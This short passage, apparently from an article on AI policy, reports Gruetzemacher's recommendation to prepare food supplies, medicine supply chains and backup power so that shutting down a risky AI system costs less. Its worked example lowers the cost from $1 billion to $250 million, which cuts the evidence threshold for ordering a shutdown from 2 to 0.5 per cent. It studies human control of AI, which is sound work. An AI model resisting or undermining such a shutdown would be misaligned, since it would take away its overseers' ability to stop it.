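Gruetzemacher therefore recommends preparing society for the shutdown as well as for the AI system. His priorities include food supplies, medicine supply chains and backup power. In the example of the national networks, preparations that cut the cost of a shutdown from $1 billion to $250 million would lower the threshold for ordering one from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Officials could then order a shutdown on weaker evidence, and a mistaken order would do a quarter of the damage.
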